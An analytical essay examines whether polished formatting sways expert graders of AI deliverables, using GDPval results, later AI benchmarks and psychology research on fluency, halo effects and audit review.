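# Presentation versus correctness in expert grading of AI work

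## How experts grade AI work, and what counts as presentation

Companies that develop AI models now test them on office work as well as exam questions. A model produces a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and a professional in the field compares it with another attempt at the same job. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the professional prefers its work. Win rates have become prominent evidence in debates about how close AI has come to expert work.

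Suppose an accountant needs a summary of a quarter's travel expenses and gets two spreadsheets. One has labelled tabs, restrained colours and a chart of spending by month, but its grand total is wrong because the formula leaves out the last row. The other is a bare grid in the default font with the right total. The accountant has to find the error before she can weigh it against the formatting. A wrong total is generally worse than an ugly page, but the choice is harder if the missing row is a four-dollar parking receipt and the plain grid needs an hour's work before anyone can show it at a meeting.

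Each spreadsheet here is a deliverable, the finished work that a grader judges. Presentation is how a deliverable looks and reads, including its layout, visual design, formatting, length and wording. "Polish" means good presentation. Substance is what the deliverable says and does, including correct facts and calculations, sound reasoning, working formulas and coverage of what the client asked for. The colour scheme is presentation and the total is substance, but the chart is harder to classify.

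### How GDPval collects its verdicts

The best-known test of this kind is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in autumn 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including nurses, lawyers, financial analysts and film editors. The published win rates come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that an experienced professional made in response. The professionals took just under seven hours per task on average.

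Experts grade by blinded pairwise comparison. A grader from the same occupation as the task reads the request and the reference files, opens two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them. In the later conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give the criterion as which deliverable "better fulfilled the task request". They required at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and staff tracked how long the work took and flagged low-effort submissions. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders classed each AI deliverable as better than the human one (a win), as good as it (a tie), or worse (a loss). Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard lists both a win rate and a combined rate of wins and ties, so the same model can have two rather different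 scores.

The researchers took three samples from each model for every task, and three graders judged each sample, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model across the subset. The graders worked deliberately. A comparison took over an hour on average, and graders seeing a task for the first time spent 109 minutes. They also wrote detailed justifications for their choices.

The blinding was incomplete because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged, and style can reveal the author. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation could therefore affect a verdict indirectly, if a grader recognised a model's style and marked the work up or down for that reason. How often this happened is unknown.

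How far do graders agree? The researchers scored each verdict 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders of the same sample as

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the two scores. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite winners as 0, and a tie against a win or a loss as one half. Averaged over pairs of graders, this came to 71%. It does not follow that two graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time, because near misses earn half credit. For scale, two graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%, and two who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score about 56%. Agreement was also higher for the weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell apart from a professional's. Among strong models, where the interesting comparisons lie, it was presumably below the average.

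Some of that disagreement may be noise, and some may reflect different priorities. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* raises the possibility that different graders weigh accuracy, aesthetics and usability differently. The agreement figure cannot show whether they do, because each grader gave only one overall verdict. Two accountants could agree that a workbook looks good but has the wrong total, and still pick different winners.

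Patwardhan and colleagues write that, besides correctness, graders often consider "structure, style, format, aesthetics, and relevance". They list this as an advantage of the test because it makes the test useful for evaluating automated graders. The win rate omits the reasons for graders' choices, though their written justifications record some of them.

Other studies have asked experts for separate verdicts on different aspects of the work. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI on investment banking work, describes a blinded study in which bankers picked separate winners on formatting, accuracy and overall quality. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals compared slide decks on content, coherence and design, and justified each preference in one to three sentences. Separate questions help, but the answers may not be independent. *SurveyLens*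 (2026) had experts compare survey articles on outline, content and references. The paper's most plausible explanation for the pattern it found is that headings and section titles partly swayed the verdicts on content, but it did not test this directly.

Pairwise comparison also can't show whether either answer is correct, whatever the grader has in mind. If both expense summaries had the wrong total, one would still win or the two would tie. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of legal grading, objects more generally that a preference alone ranks one answer against another without measuring either against a fixed standard. But the review also covers a study that provides good evidence for the method. Attorneys who compared answers in pairs recovered the order of the quality levels almost perfectly, while their scores on a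 rubric (a list of specific criteria) barely recovered it at all. Experts may well be better at judging which of two answers is better than at judging how good either one is.

### Visual appeal, functional formatting, length and thoroughness

When people say that a deliverable won on presentation, they may mean any of four things, each of which at some point becomes partly a matter of substance.

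Visual appeal comes closest to pure presentation, since a new typeface or palette usually leaves every fact in a document unchanged. But design also directs attention. When the most important number on a slide is also the largest, the audience can see that it matters, which they could not see from uniform text. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) ran into this distinction when it tried to use language models to rank slide decks. The models' comparisons were unstable and reacted to incidental features such as colour palette and the content of images, when the researchers cared about structure and design, so people chose the decks instead. In some occupations, such as film and video editing, which GDPval includes, appearance is most of the job.

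Functional formatting is formatting that a reader needs to use the work, such as legible charts, labelled tabs and units in column headings. If a chart's axis labels run off the page, the reader can't use the data even if they are perfect. Functional formatting is easy to confuse with formatting that is a matter of taste. When Patwardhan and colleagues wrote instructions to improve GPT-5's output, they combined the two in a single line by asking for diagrams that are legible, not "ugly" and not cropped at the edge.

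Presentation and substance are especially hard to separate in spreadsheets. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* attributes a spreadsheet's quality to the interplay of layout, formula structure, formatting and the organisation of sheets. A total computed by a formula can look identical to one typed in by hand, but only the computed total will update when an expense changes. That difference is one of substance, and a grader who never clicks on the cell will miss it.

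What counts as a presentation failure depends heavily on how the categories are defined. In the conference version of GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written justifications into factual errors, failures to follow instructions, and formatting errors. Delivering the wrong file format or leaving out a required chart counts as a failure to follow instructions. An unusable file counts as a formatting error, even though a client who cannot open it gets none of the content. These choices are defensible, but they mean that "formatting errors" in the paper's table include more than cosmetic flaws.

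Length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Ten extra pages may cover four more risks that the client should know about, or they may describe the same three risks in more words. Longer work also takes more time to read, and length is sometimes part of the request, as when a client asks for no more than five slides. GPT-5 was instructed to be "clear and comprehensive" but to avoid extra verbosity, and to limit the message that accompanies the files to four sentences.

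Thoroughness, by contrast, is mostly substance, because it concerns whether the deliverable covers what the client asked for. But a grader sees length at once and can judge thoroughness only by reading. A memo with twelve headings looks complete even if it omits the one issue that would stop the deal, and a two-page memo that covers little besides that issue may be the better piece of work.

### Why a polished deliverable may win

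The presentation effect is the change in a grader's verdict that presentation alone causes, with substance held fixed. Let *P*(*s*, *p*) be the share of graders who prefer a deliverable with substance *s* and presentation *p* to some fixed rival. The presentation effect is then

*P*(*s*, polished) − *P*(*s*, plain).

If a plain workbook beats the rival in 40 comparisons out of 100, and a restyled copy with the same cells and the same formulas beats it in 55, the effect is 15 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) An ordinary comparison between models does not supply this quantity, because two models' deliverables differ in substance as well. Write *s*₁ for the substance of the polished deliverable and *s*₀ for that of the plain one. The gap between them is

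*P*(*s*₁, polished) − *P*(*s*₀, plain) = [*P*(*s*₁, polished) − *P*(*s*₁, plain)] + [*P*(*s*₁, plain) − *P*(*s*₀, plain)].

The first bracketed term on the right-hand side is the presentation effect, and the second is the contribution of substance. Win rates give only the left-hand side.

So when a polished deliverable wins, there are three possible reasons, and more than one may hold at once:

- **Polish caused the verdict.** The grader liked the look of the work and let that settle the matter, or read it less critically. With the same content in a plain layout, it would have lost.
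- **Polish came with better substance.** Whoever took care over the layout also took care over the sums. The grader chose the work for its sums, and it would have won in any font.
- **Polish was part of what the client asked for.** The request called for a deck to put before a board, or the profession expects one as a matter of course, and the plain version did not do the job.

Polish and substance might improve together in AI models. OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make clearer and better-designed slides, spreadsheets and documents. It also claims that the model achieved a record score on legal assignments that test for accuracy, and that it scored higher than its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval. If graders prefer such a model's work to an older model's, the preference alone isn't enough to tell which improvement they noticed.

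Requests for polish are also common. The original GDPval prompts must have included some detailed formatting expectations, because Patwardhan and colleagues cut these, among other details, to make a deliberately vaguer version. A nurse with 18 years' experience praised the healthcare tasks for requiring "clinical accuracy and professional formatting".

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) addresses the same problem on a French website where members of the public vote between chatbot answers. It concludes that presentation may be part of an answer's quality, a separate influence on preference, or both, and that telling these apart takes an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. Such an experiment can show whether polish changes verdicts when the substance is no better, but it doesn't seem to show whether the change is a mistake. A grader who is swayed by an attractive layout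 and a grader who correctly marks down a deck unfit for the board will both change their verdicts when the layout changes. Deciding which of them is mistaken requires looking at what the client asked for and what the profession expects.

One view of expert grading is that good presentation misleads graders by distracting them from errors and making weak content seem more credible than it is. If so, a win rate overstates how good the work is, perhaps by more as models get better at presentation.

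The other view is that presentation is part of professional quality, because people have to read the work, navigate it and show it to others. If so, graders are right to reward polish, and a score that ignored it would measure something few employers want to buy.

The two views part on four questions:

- Do experts miss errors in polished work?
- How much of a model's win rate remains after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting?
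- What happens to verdicts in controlled experiments, when researchers plant an error in a deliverable or strip out its formatting and leave the rest alone?
- What does a win rate tell an employer about readiness for use where errors are costly?

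## What GDPval found: one model stronger on looks, another on accuracy

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the initial GDPval results, which OpenAI published in autumn 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human professional's or better, against about 39% for OpenAI's own GPT-5. The test also covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and three older OpenAI models. Newer models have replaced all of these, but people still repeat the explanation published with the scores, that Claude was better on looks and GPT-5 on accuracy.

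In the original paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that Claude excelled on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled on accuracy, such as following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. There is little evidence that GPT-5's work was much more correct, and only mixed evidence that Claude owed its lead to looks, so the results don't establish that looks mattered more to graders than accuracy. The win rates also aren't a direct comparison of the two models, because graders compared each model's work with a human's.

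"Accuracy" was also an odd word for what the paper described, because a model can deliver the right type of file with every requested section and still get the total wrong. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues dropped the word and wrote that GPT-5 excelled at following instructions, for example by producing the requested format and including all the requested sections. On their poster for the same conference, they again credited GPT-5 with accuracy and calculation.

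### Why the models lost

The researchers' model sorted the graders' justifications into errors of fact, instruction-following and formatting, and also gave them narrower labels. In the original analysis, each deliverable got at most one label, and none if the grader's reasoning was unclear. If a grader complained about both a wrong total and a sloppy layout, the label would cover only one of those complaints.

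On this basis, the original paper reported that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Gemini and Grok often promised files they did not deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. The conference version includes a table of the labels, but its figures for GPT-5 do not fit the original paper's claim about formatting. The table below combines the four instruction-following labels.

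| Complaint (share of all samples) | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 8.54% | 10.04% | 23.43% | 22.57% |
| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |
| Unusable files | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.36% | 0.86% |

GPT-5 drew more complaints about instructions than about formatting, and slightly more complaints about instructions than Claude did. The percentages match whole numbers out of 1,980, the number of comparisons per model, so the counts can be recovered. Graders complained of factual errors 53 times for Claude and 44 times for GPT-5, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. They complained of broken formatting 51 times for Claude and 100 times for GPT-5, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The table therefore supports the claim that Claude's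 files looked better, but it is only weak evidence that GPT-5's were more accurate.

It doesn't refute the claim about accuracy, though. A factual error appears in the table only if a grader noticed it and gave it as a reason. If experts overlook errors in attractive work, Claude's error count would be too low, making the model seem more accurate than it is. Checking this would require an independent count of the errors in each deliverable, which Patwardhan and colleagues do not report.

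Most of Claude's lead has no recorded explanation. The two models' win-or-tie rates differ by nearly nine points, but their complaint rates in the table differ by just over three. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and the table lists complaints for only 18% of its comparisons, so at least 70% of its losses have no label. Some justifications were presumably too vague to sort, and in other cases the human's work may have been better even though GPT-5's had no obvious fault.

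Some of GPT-5's losses are doubtful. When other experts reviewed the deliverables that had lost, they preferred the model's work to the human's in 23% of their ratings.

### Results by file type

Claude had the best results on every type of file, and GPT-5 led only on pure text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists the win rates from the paper's chart. On pure text, GPT-5's win rate was 22% and Claude's was 14%. Claude led 45% to 36% on Excel files, and reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. In a mixed category of other formats, the two models were almost level, at 50% and 49%.

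The Decoder infers that layout and visual design probably influence the graders. On this view, neat formatting and strong visuals can win a model higher grades even when its content is no better, whereas plain text is judged only on its writing and reasoning.

That may be right, but the jump from text to other files is weak evidence for it. GPT-5's win rate also rose by 14 points between text and spreadsheets, even though formatting was supposedly its weakness. The occupations and kinds of task also differ between file types, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, so the text tasks may simply be ones where human professionals are hard to beat. There are also few text tasks, since PDFs, spreadsheets and the "other" formats make up over 80% of the deliverables and the rest includes PowerPoint as well as pure text.

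It is also unclear whether the researchers sorted the results by the file type the task called for or the type the model handed in. In the second case, a model that failed to produce a spreadsheet and just wrote a reply would count as a text case, and almost certainly as a loss. Some of the low win rate on text would then reflect missing files rather than poor writing.

The contrast between the two models is more informative than the overall jump. Claude trailed GPT-5 by eight points on text and led it by nine on spreadsheets. If both models faced the same tasks within each category, task difficulty doesn't easily explain that swing, and Claude was probably better at making files. But graders may have preferred a spreadsheet for reasons other than its looks, such as working formulas or a chart that the client wanted.

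The two models also worked with different tools. The researchers ran Claude through its app so that it could use an upgraded feature for creating and analysing files. They gave GPT-5 web search, some extra software libraries and a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. In the conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues add that they also ran Gemini and Grok through their developers' apps, and that Claude's app handled files more reliably than Anthropic's interface for programmers.

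GDPval compared products as much as models, so part of Claude's advantage on slides and PDFs may have come from Anthropic's file-making software. This matters a good deal for the claim that Claude itself had better visual judgement, but less for whether graders reward looks, since a grader sees the same slide whatever software made it. The incomplete blinding could also have biased the results in either direction.

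### The prompting experiment

Over half of the PDFs GPT-5 generated contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. They suspected that better instructions could fix many of these problems, so they wrote a long general-purpose prompt and had graders compare the new deliverables with the human ones.

Much of the prompt concerns appearance. The researchers told GPT-5 to use common fonts and avoid a special hyphen character that some computers display badly (probably a source of the black squares). Before submitting anything, GPT-5 had to convert every page and slide into an image and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. It had to fix any problems it found, then run all the checks again.

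When instructed to inspect its work visually, GPT-5 did so in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, which is still poor. The win rate rose by five percentage points.

If only the formatting had changed, those five points would estimate the effect of presentation, at least for formatting faults as bad as GPT-5's. But the researchers also told GPT-5 to check its deliverables for correctness, match each of the client's instructions to the part of the deliverable that met it, and make its solution as complete as it could. They also asked it to cut unnecessary words and admit when it couldn't do part of the task. A deliverable that improved in any of these ways might deserve to win more often, however plain its layout.

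They also changed the scaffolding, the software around the model. GPT-5 could now fetch material from the internet. It also made four attempts at each task, and another instance of GPT-5 picked the best one. This selection can improve every aspect of a deliverable, including its accuracy, because the second instance may reject an attempt with a wrong total in favor of one with the right total before any human sees it.

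Patwardhan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the five points include the effect of these scaffolding changes. In the text they credit the gain to prompting, and they label the relevant chart as a prompt-tuning experiment. In the chart's caption, however, they attribute GPT-5's improvement to prompt-tuning and scaffolding together, and on their conference poster they present the five points as part of what additional reasoning, prompting and scaffolding achieved. The caption and the poster suggest that the five points cover both prompting and scaffolding, including the choice of the best of four, but the wording allows either reading.

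The package raised GPT-5's results by five points, less than Claude's lead of nearly nine, even though it removed GPT-5's most obvious defect and probably improved other things as well. If graders decided mainly by looks, the gain might have been larger. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, which has no special connection with formatting, improved its results by up to 6.1 points.

Five points may not be a ceiling, however. The repair was partial, since nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors. An average over all tasks can also hide a larger effect on some of them. If the changes visibly affected only half of the deliverables, a five-point gain overall would mean a ten-point gain on that half. Some of the other instructions may also have reduced GPT-5's wins. For instance, graders who like long documents would have penalised it for cutting words.

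A cleaner test would have replaced the black squares in GPT-5's original PDFs with the right characters, changed nothing else, and shown the files to new graders. Even then, part of any gain would come from legibility, a functional aspect of formatting that the client would be right to care about.

### Higher scores, and more ties

OpenAI's scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied against professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro in 74.1%. The post also lists the share of clear wins, which can be subtracted from these figures to get the share of ties.

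| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 74.1% |

More than half of the rise in wins or ties from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking comes from ties. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform at or above a human expert level. That is fair, since it lost only 29% of its comparisons, but graders clearly preferred its work just under half the time. The updated results on the ICLR 2026 poster show several models above 50% and a top model at roughly 74% wins or ties, probably GPT-5.2 Pro, whose score matches.

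The figures in OpenAI's launch post don't show how much of the improvement in GDPval verdicts came from better presentation and how much from more accurate content. The post promotes both. It shows spreadsheets and slides from the old and new models side by side to demonstrate better "sophistication and formatting", and it reports that ChatGPT answers containing errors became 30% less common, though other AI models did the error-checking. On an internal test of spreadsheets that a junior investment banker might build, the average score rose from 59.1% to 68.4%, but those tasks require proper formatting and citations as well as a working financial model.

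OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Thinking also had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacked. The launch brought new spreadsheet and presentation features as well. Better file-making tools may account for part of the gain, so the comparison between OpenAI's own models has some of the same weakness as the 2025 comparison between GPT-5 and Claude.

OpenAI quotes one GDPval judge on an especially good deliverable. The judge praised its "surprisingly well designed layout" and its advice, but added that one of the two files still had "some minor errors to correct". This is a single comment that OpenAI picked for a product launch, so it is weak evidence. Still, the judge noticed both the polish and the errors, and evidently thought the errors small enough to forgive.

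By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped leading with GDPval, and the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for that model, have no GDPval score. Presentation is still prominent in the text. OpenAI says the model produces polished documents, spreadsheets and presentations, follows a client's existing templates better than any other OpenAI model, and makes well-laid-out slides that convey key points succinctly. It also says it trained Astra to include only the context that matters instead of repeating unnecessary information. If that worked, Astra's deliverables should be shorter for the same substance, and a grader who mistakes length for thoroughness would mark them down.

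### Whether the split between the developers lasted

The most direct successor to the 2025 comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Its GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. These ratings don't measure how often experts prefer a model's work to a professional's. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2. On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 70% of comparisons.

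Claude models have stayed at or near the top. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models released as late as November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are about ten points behind, well within the margin of error. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. These are overall ratings, so they don't show whether Claude is still strongest on looks.

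Another test by the same company does rate looks separately. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Each deliverable is graded against a rubric for meeting specific requirements and reaching the right conclusions. Separate pairwise comparisons are used to grade the quality of its analysis and how professionally it is presented. The company says this exposes work that looks polished but is wrong or lacks rigour.

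A panel of three language models, rather than human experts, decides the comparisons, according to *What is AA-Briefcase?*, an explainer by the software vendor eesel AI. Human professionals might rank the work differently.

At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the rubric and on analysis, and it and Claude Opus 4.8 were the top two on presentation. This differs from the 2025 pattern, in which an OpenAI model was thought to be the accurate one. Although it ranked first, Claude Fable 5 met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

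The models with the best presentation visually inspected their own output far more often before submitting it. Artificial Analysis counted an average of 21 visual inspections per task for Claude Fable 5 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 2 for GPT-5.4 Mini and about 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may both inspect more and design better. But it is consistent with the GDPval prompting experiment, in which GPT-5's formatting improved once it started inspecting its pages.

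By September, an OpenAI model led on presentation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above all other models on presentation in AA-Briefcase. OpenAI's launch post for Astra also shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Fable 5 on internal design tasks, by 47.4% to 35.8%, but behind it on data science tasks, by 30.5% to 34.7%. These tests are private, and a score on "design tasks" may not reflect how good a business report looks. But if the scores measure roughly what their names suggest, the 2025 roles had reversed, with the OpenAI model stronger on design and the Claude model stronger on analysis.

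So the split was not a lasting difference between the two developers. Similar splits do recur between individual models, and the bankers' study in *BankerToolBench* found one among models from 2026. They can also occur between two models from the same developer. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, Astra did better on the rubric and on analysis but worse on presentation.

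On GDPval-AA, which uses a single overall verdict, Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a drop is to be expected if overall verdicts depend heavily on presentation. But Astra also took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so its deliverables may have been less thorough.

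## The case that good presentation misleads expert graders

When a model with better analysis but worse presentation gets a lower overall rating than its rival, the graders may have good reasons, or the rival's presentation may have misled them. The argument that they were misled starts with the fact that graders see a deliverable's presentation as soon as they open the file, but have to look for its substance.

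The accountant with two expense summaries sees the tabs and colours within seconds, but to find the missing row she has to click on the total, read which cells the formula adds up and compare them with the list of expenses. A large financial model contains thousands of formulas, so she would check some and trust the rest. Before she starts checking, most of what she knows about the workbook is how it looks. If it is easy to read, she may take that as a sign of quality and check fewer cells.

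Good presentation can mislead even a careful grader, because rechecking everything would take about as long as doing the work. GDPval's graders took longer than participants in psychology experiments usually do, but they still spent far less time than the professionals had spent on the task, and in that time they had to review the request, the reference files and at least two deliverables.

Polish could raise the win rate of a flawed deliverable by making it more attractive or by making the flaw harder to notice. Let *d* be the chance that the grader finds the flaw, *a* the chance that she prefers the deliverable if she misses it, and *b* the chance that she prefers it if she finds it. The win rate is then

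*P* = (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*.

As an invented example, suppose a flawed deliverable wins 60% of its comparisons when the grader misses the flaw and 20% when she finds it. If she finds it half the time, the deliverable wins 40% overall. If a better layout cuts her chance of finding the flaw to 30% and changes nothing else, it wins 48%. A better layout might also raise the 60% and 20% win rates directly. But a grader who finds the flaw and still picks the better-looking deliverable has at least weighed the flaw against the presentation, which she can't do if she misses it. The claim that polish hides errors is therefore about how often graders find flaws, while much of the psychological evidence usually cited for it concerns how often they choose a flawed deliverable when they have missed the flaw.

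### Why easy reading can pass for truth

Processing fluency is how easily people read or perceive something. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether it affects belief. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half of the 32 statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected from guessing, and the easier-to-read ones true significantly more often.

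The colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the effect comes from presentation alone. It is small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect on belief, about 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). The students presumably had little other information to judge by, and anyone who knows Chile can ignore the colour.

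One explanation, from Schwarz (2004), is that people hold informal theories about what mental ease means. Familiar claims are easier to take in, and people tend to treat them as true. When clear print makes a claim easy to read, they notice the ease but not its cause. Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) reviewed this literature in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* and argued that many sources of ease, from legible type to simple wording, affect judgment in much the same way. A later review by Schwarz and colleagues (2020) covers effects on judgments of trust, risk, popularity and beauty as well as truth. If they are right, a clean layout, plain sentences and a familiar template would all push a grader in the same direction.

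Side-by-side grading may bring these effects out. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, stress how easy something feels relative to what surrounds it. A grader who opens a tidy report next to a cramped one gets that contrast.

There is much less support for the idea that easy reading makes people check less. Alter and colleagues (2007) ran four experiments in which participants either read text that was hard to make out or furrowed their brows while they worked. The difficulty made them rely less on intuitive shortcuts, and in one experiment it improved their performance on logic problems. On this account, difficulty prompts more careful thinking, and a document that reads smoothly doesn't. But the best-known result of this kind hasn't held up. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment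 on trick maths questions with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that a hard-to-read font didn't change how many people answered correctly.

So there isn't much reason to think that an ugly font makes an accountant check more carefully than a clean one does. If polish does reduce checking, it more likely does so by giving her a good opinion of the work.

### The halo effect

Army officers rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, but Thorndike (1920) noticed that a man who scored well on one tended to score well on all of them. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for a single judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. For three other raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence and .39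 with leadership. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even".

Fit cadets may really have been somewhat better leaders, so Thorndike had to use what else he knew to judge whether a correlation was too high. He argued, for instance, that skill at flying is a specialised ability whose true correlation with general ability as an officer could hardly exceed .40 among the cadets. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that such correlations can't establish that one judgment influenced another, because good qualities may simply occur together. Likewise, a study that finds polished reports scoring higher on accuracy can't establish that the polish influenced the accuracy scores.

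In one experiment, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked French accent recorded two interviews of about seven minutes each. He was warm and respectful of his students in one, and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students saw one version. On an eight-point scale of how much they liked him, those who saw the warm interview averaged 5.48, compared with 3.18 for those who saw the cold one.

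The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm interview found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, compared with very few of the cold group. He might have smiled more when he was being nice, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. Because the tapes were silent, this check couldn't rule out a change in his accent.

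Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people use a general impression to fill in what they don't know. In the strong version, the impression changes how they judge even things they can observe clearly, such as a man's face. The weak version alone can mislead an expert grader. If the accountant checks 20 formulas out of 2,000, she has to guess at the other 1,980, and her general impression of the model can shape that guess. If the strong version holds, she could examine a doubtful assumption in a good-looking model and find it reasonable.

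In the instructor experiment, a general impression influenced ratings of particular features. For layout to hide errors, the influence has to run the other way, from a particular feature to the apparent quality of the content. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer. Male students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it than when they believed that an unattractive woman had, even though they could judge its quality from the full text. The effect was especially strong when the essay was relatively poor. If layout has a similar effect, a good template may help weak work most, but the experiment didn't test the appearance of the document itself.

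People are also bad at noticing their own halo effects. Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the instructor act cold got the direction of influence backwards, saying that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Graders' written reasons, including the justifications in GDPval, are limited evidence of how much formatting affected their grades. A grader who thinks less of an argument because the page is ugly may sincerely report that the argument was weak, and researchers would then count the complaint as one about substance. The number of complaints about formatting could therefore understate its effect. It could also overstate the effect, since an ugly chart is easier to describe than a vague sense that the analysis is thin.

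### Investors, website visitors and auditors

Undergraduates judging Chilean geography are in a very different position from a professional reading a valuation report. Research on documents is more comparable, and its results are less one-sided.

Townsend and Shu (2010), in *When and how aesthetics influences financial decisions*, ran three studies of hypothetical investments, where decision-makers claim to ignore aesthetics. A document's design affected how people valued a company's stock, but only in some situations. Drawing attention to the influence of design changed the effect. Design also had less influence when the investment was in something whose looks are valued in themselves. Perhaps people who are already thinking about looks know to discount them. If that carries over to expert grading, presentation may be less likely to mislead a film editor than an accountant who doesn't think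 of herself as caring about design.

Ordinary users often cite a website's design when they explain why they find it credible or not. In *How Do Users Evaluate the Credibility of Web Sites?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2003), more than 2,500 people compared pairs of sites and commented on their credibility. About 46% of the comments mentioned design, more than any other topic, though the reasons people give aren't always what influenced them. In a companion study from 2002, specialists in health and finance judged sites in their own fields and paid much more attention to the quality and source of the information. Expertise seems to help, but the study included few specialists, and they knew it was about credibility.

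The best parallel to expert grading is the review of audit work. A junior auditor examines part of a client's accounts and writes up the evidence and a conclusion in workpapers. A more senior auditor then reviews them, usually without repeating the whole job. Rich, Solomon and Trotman (1997), in *The Audit Review Process*, described this process as an exercise in persuasion. The junior wants approval and knows who will be reading, so he can write up the evidence in whatever way is likely to convince the reviewer, although the reviewer was once a junior and knows this.

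Reviewers can defend themselves well against misleading presentation when they are aware of it. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, had auditors review a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay what it owed. Some got a neutral memo, and others got a stylised one that played up the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the rest. The auditors relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was stylised than when it was neutral.

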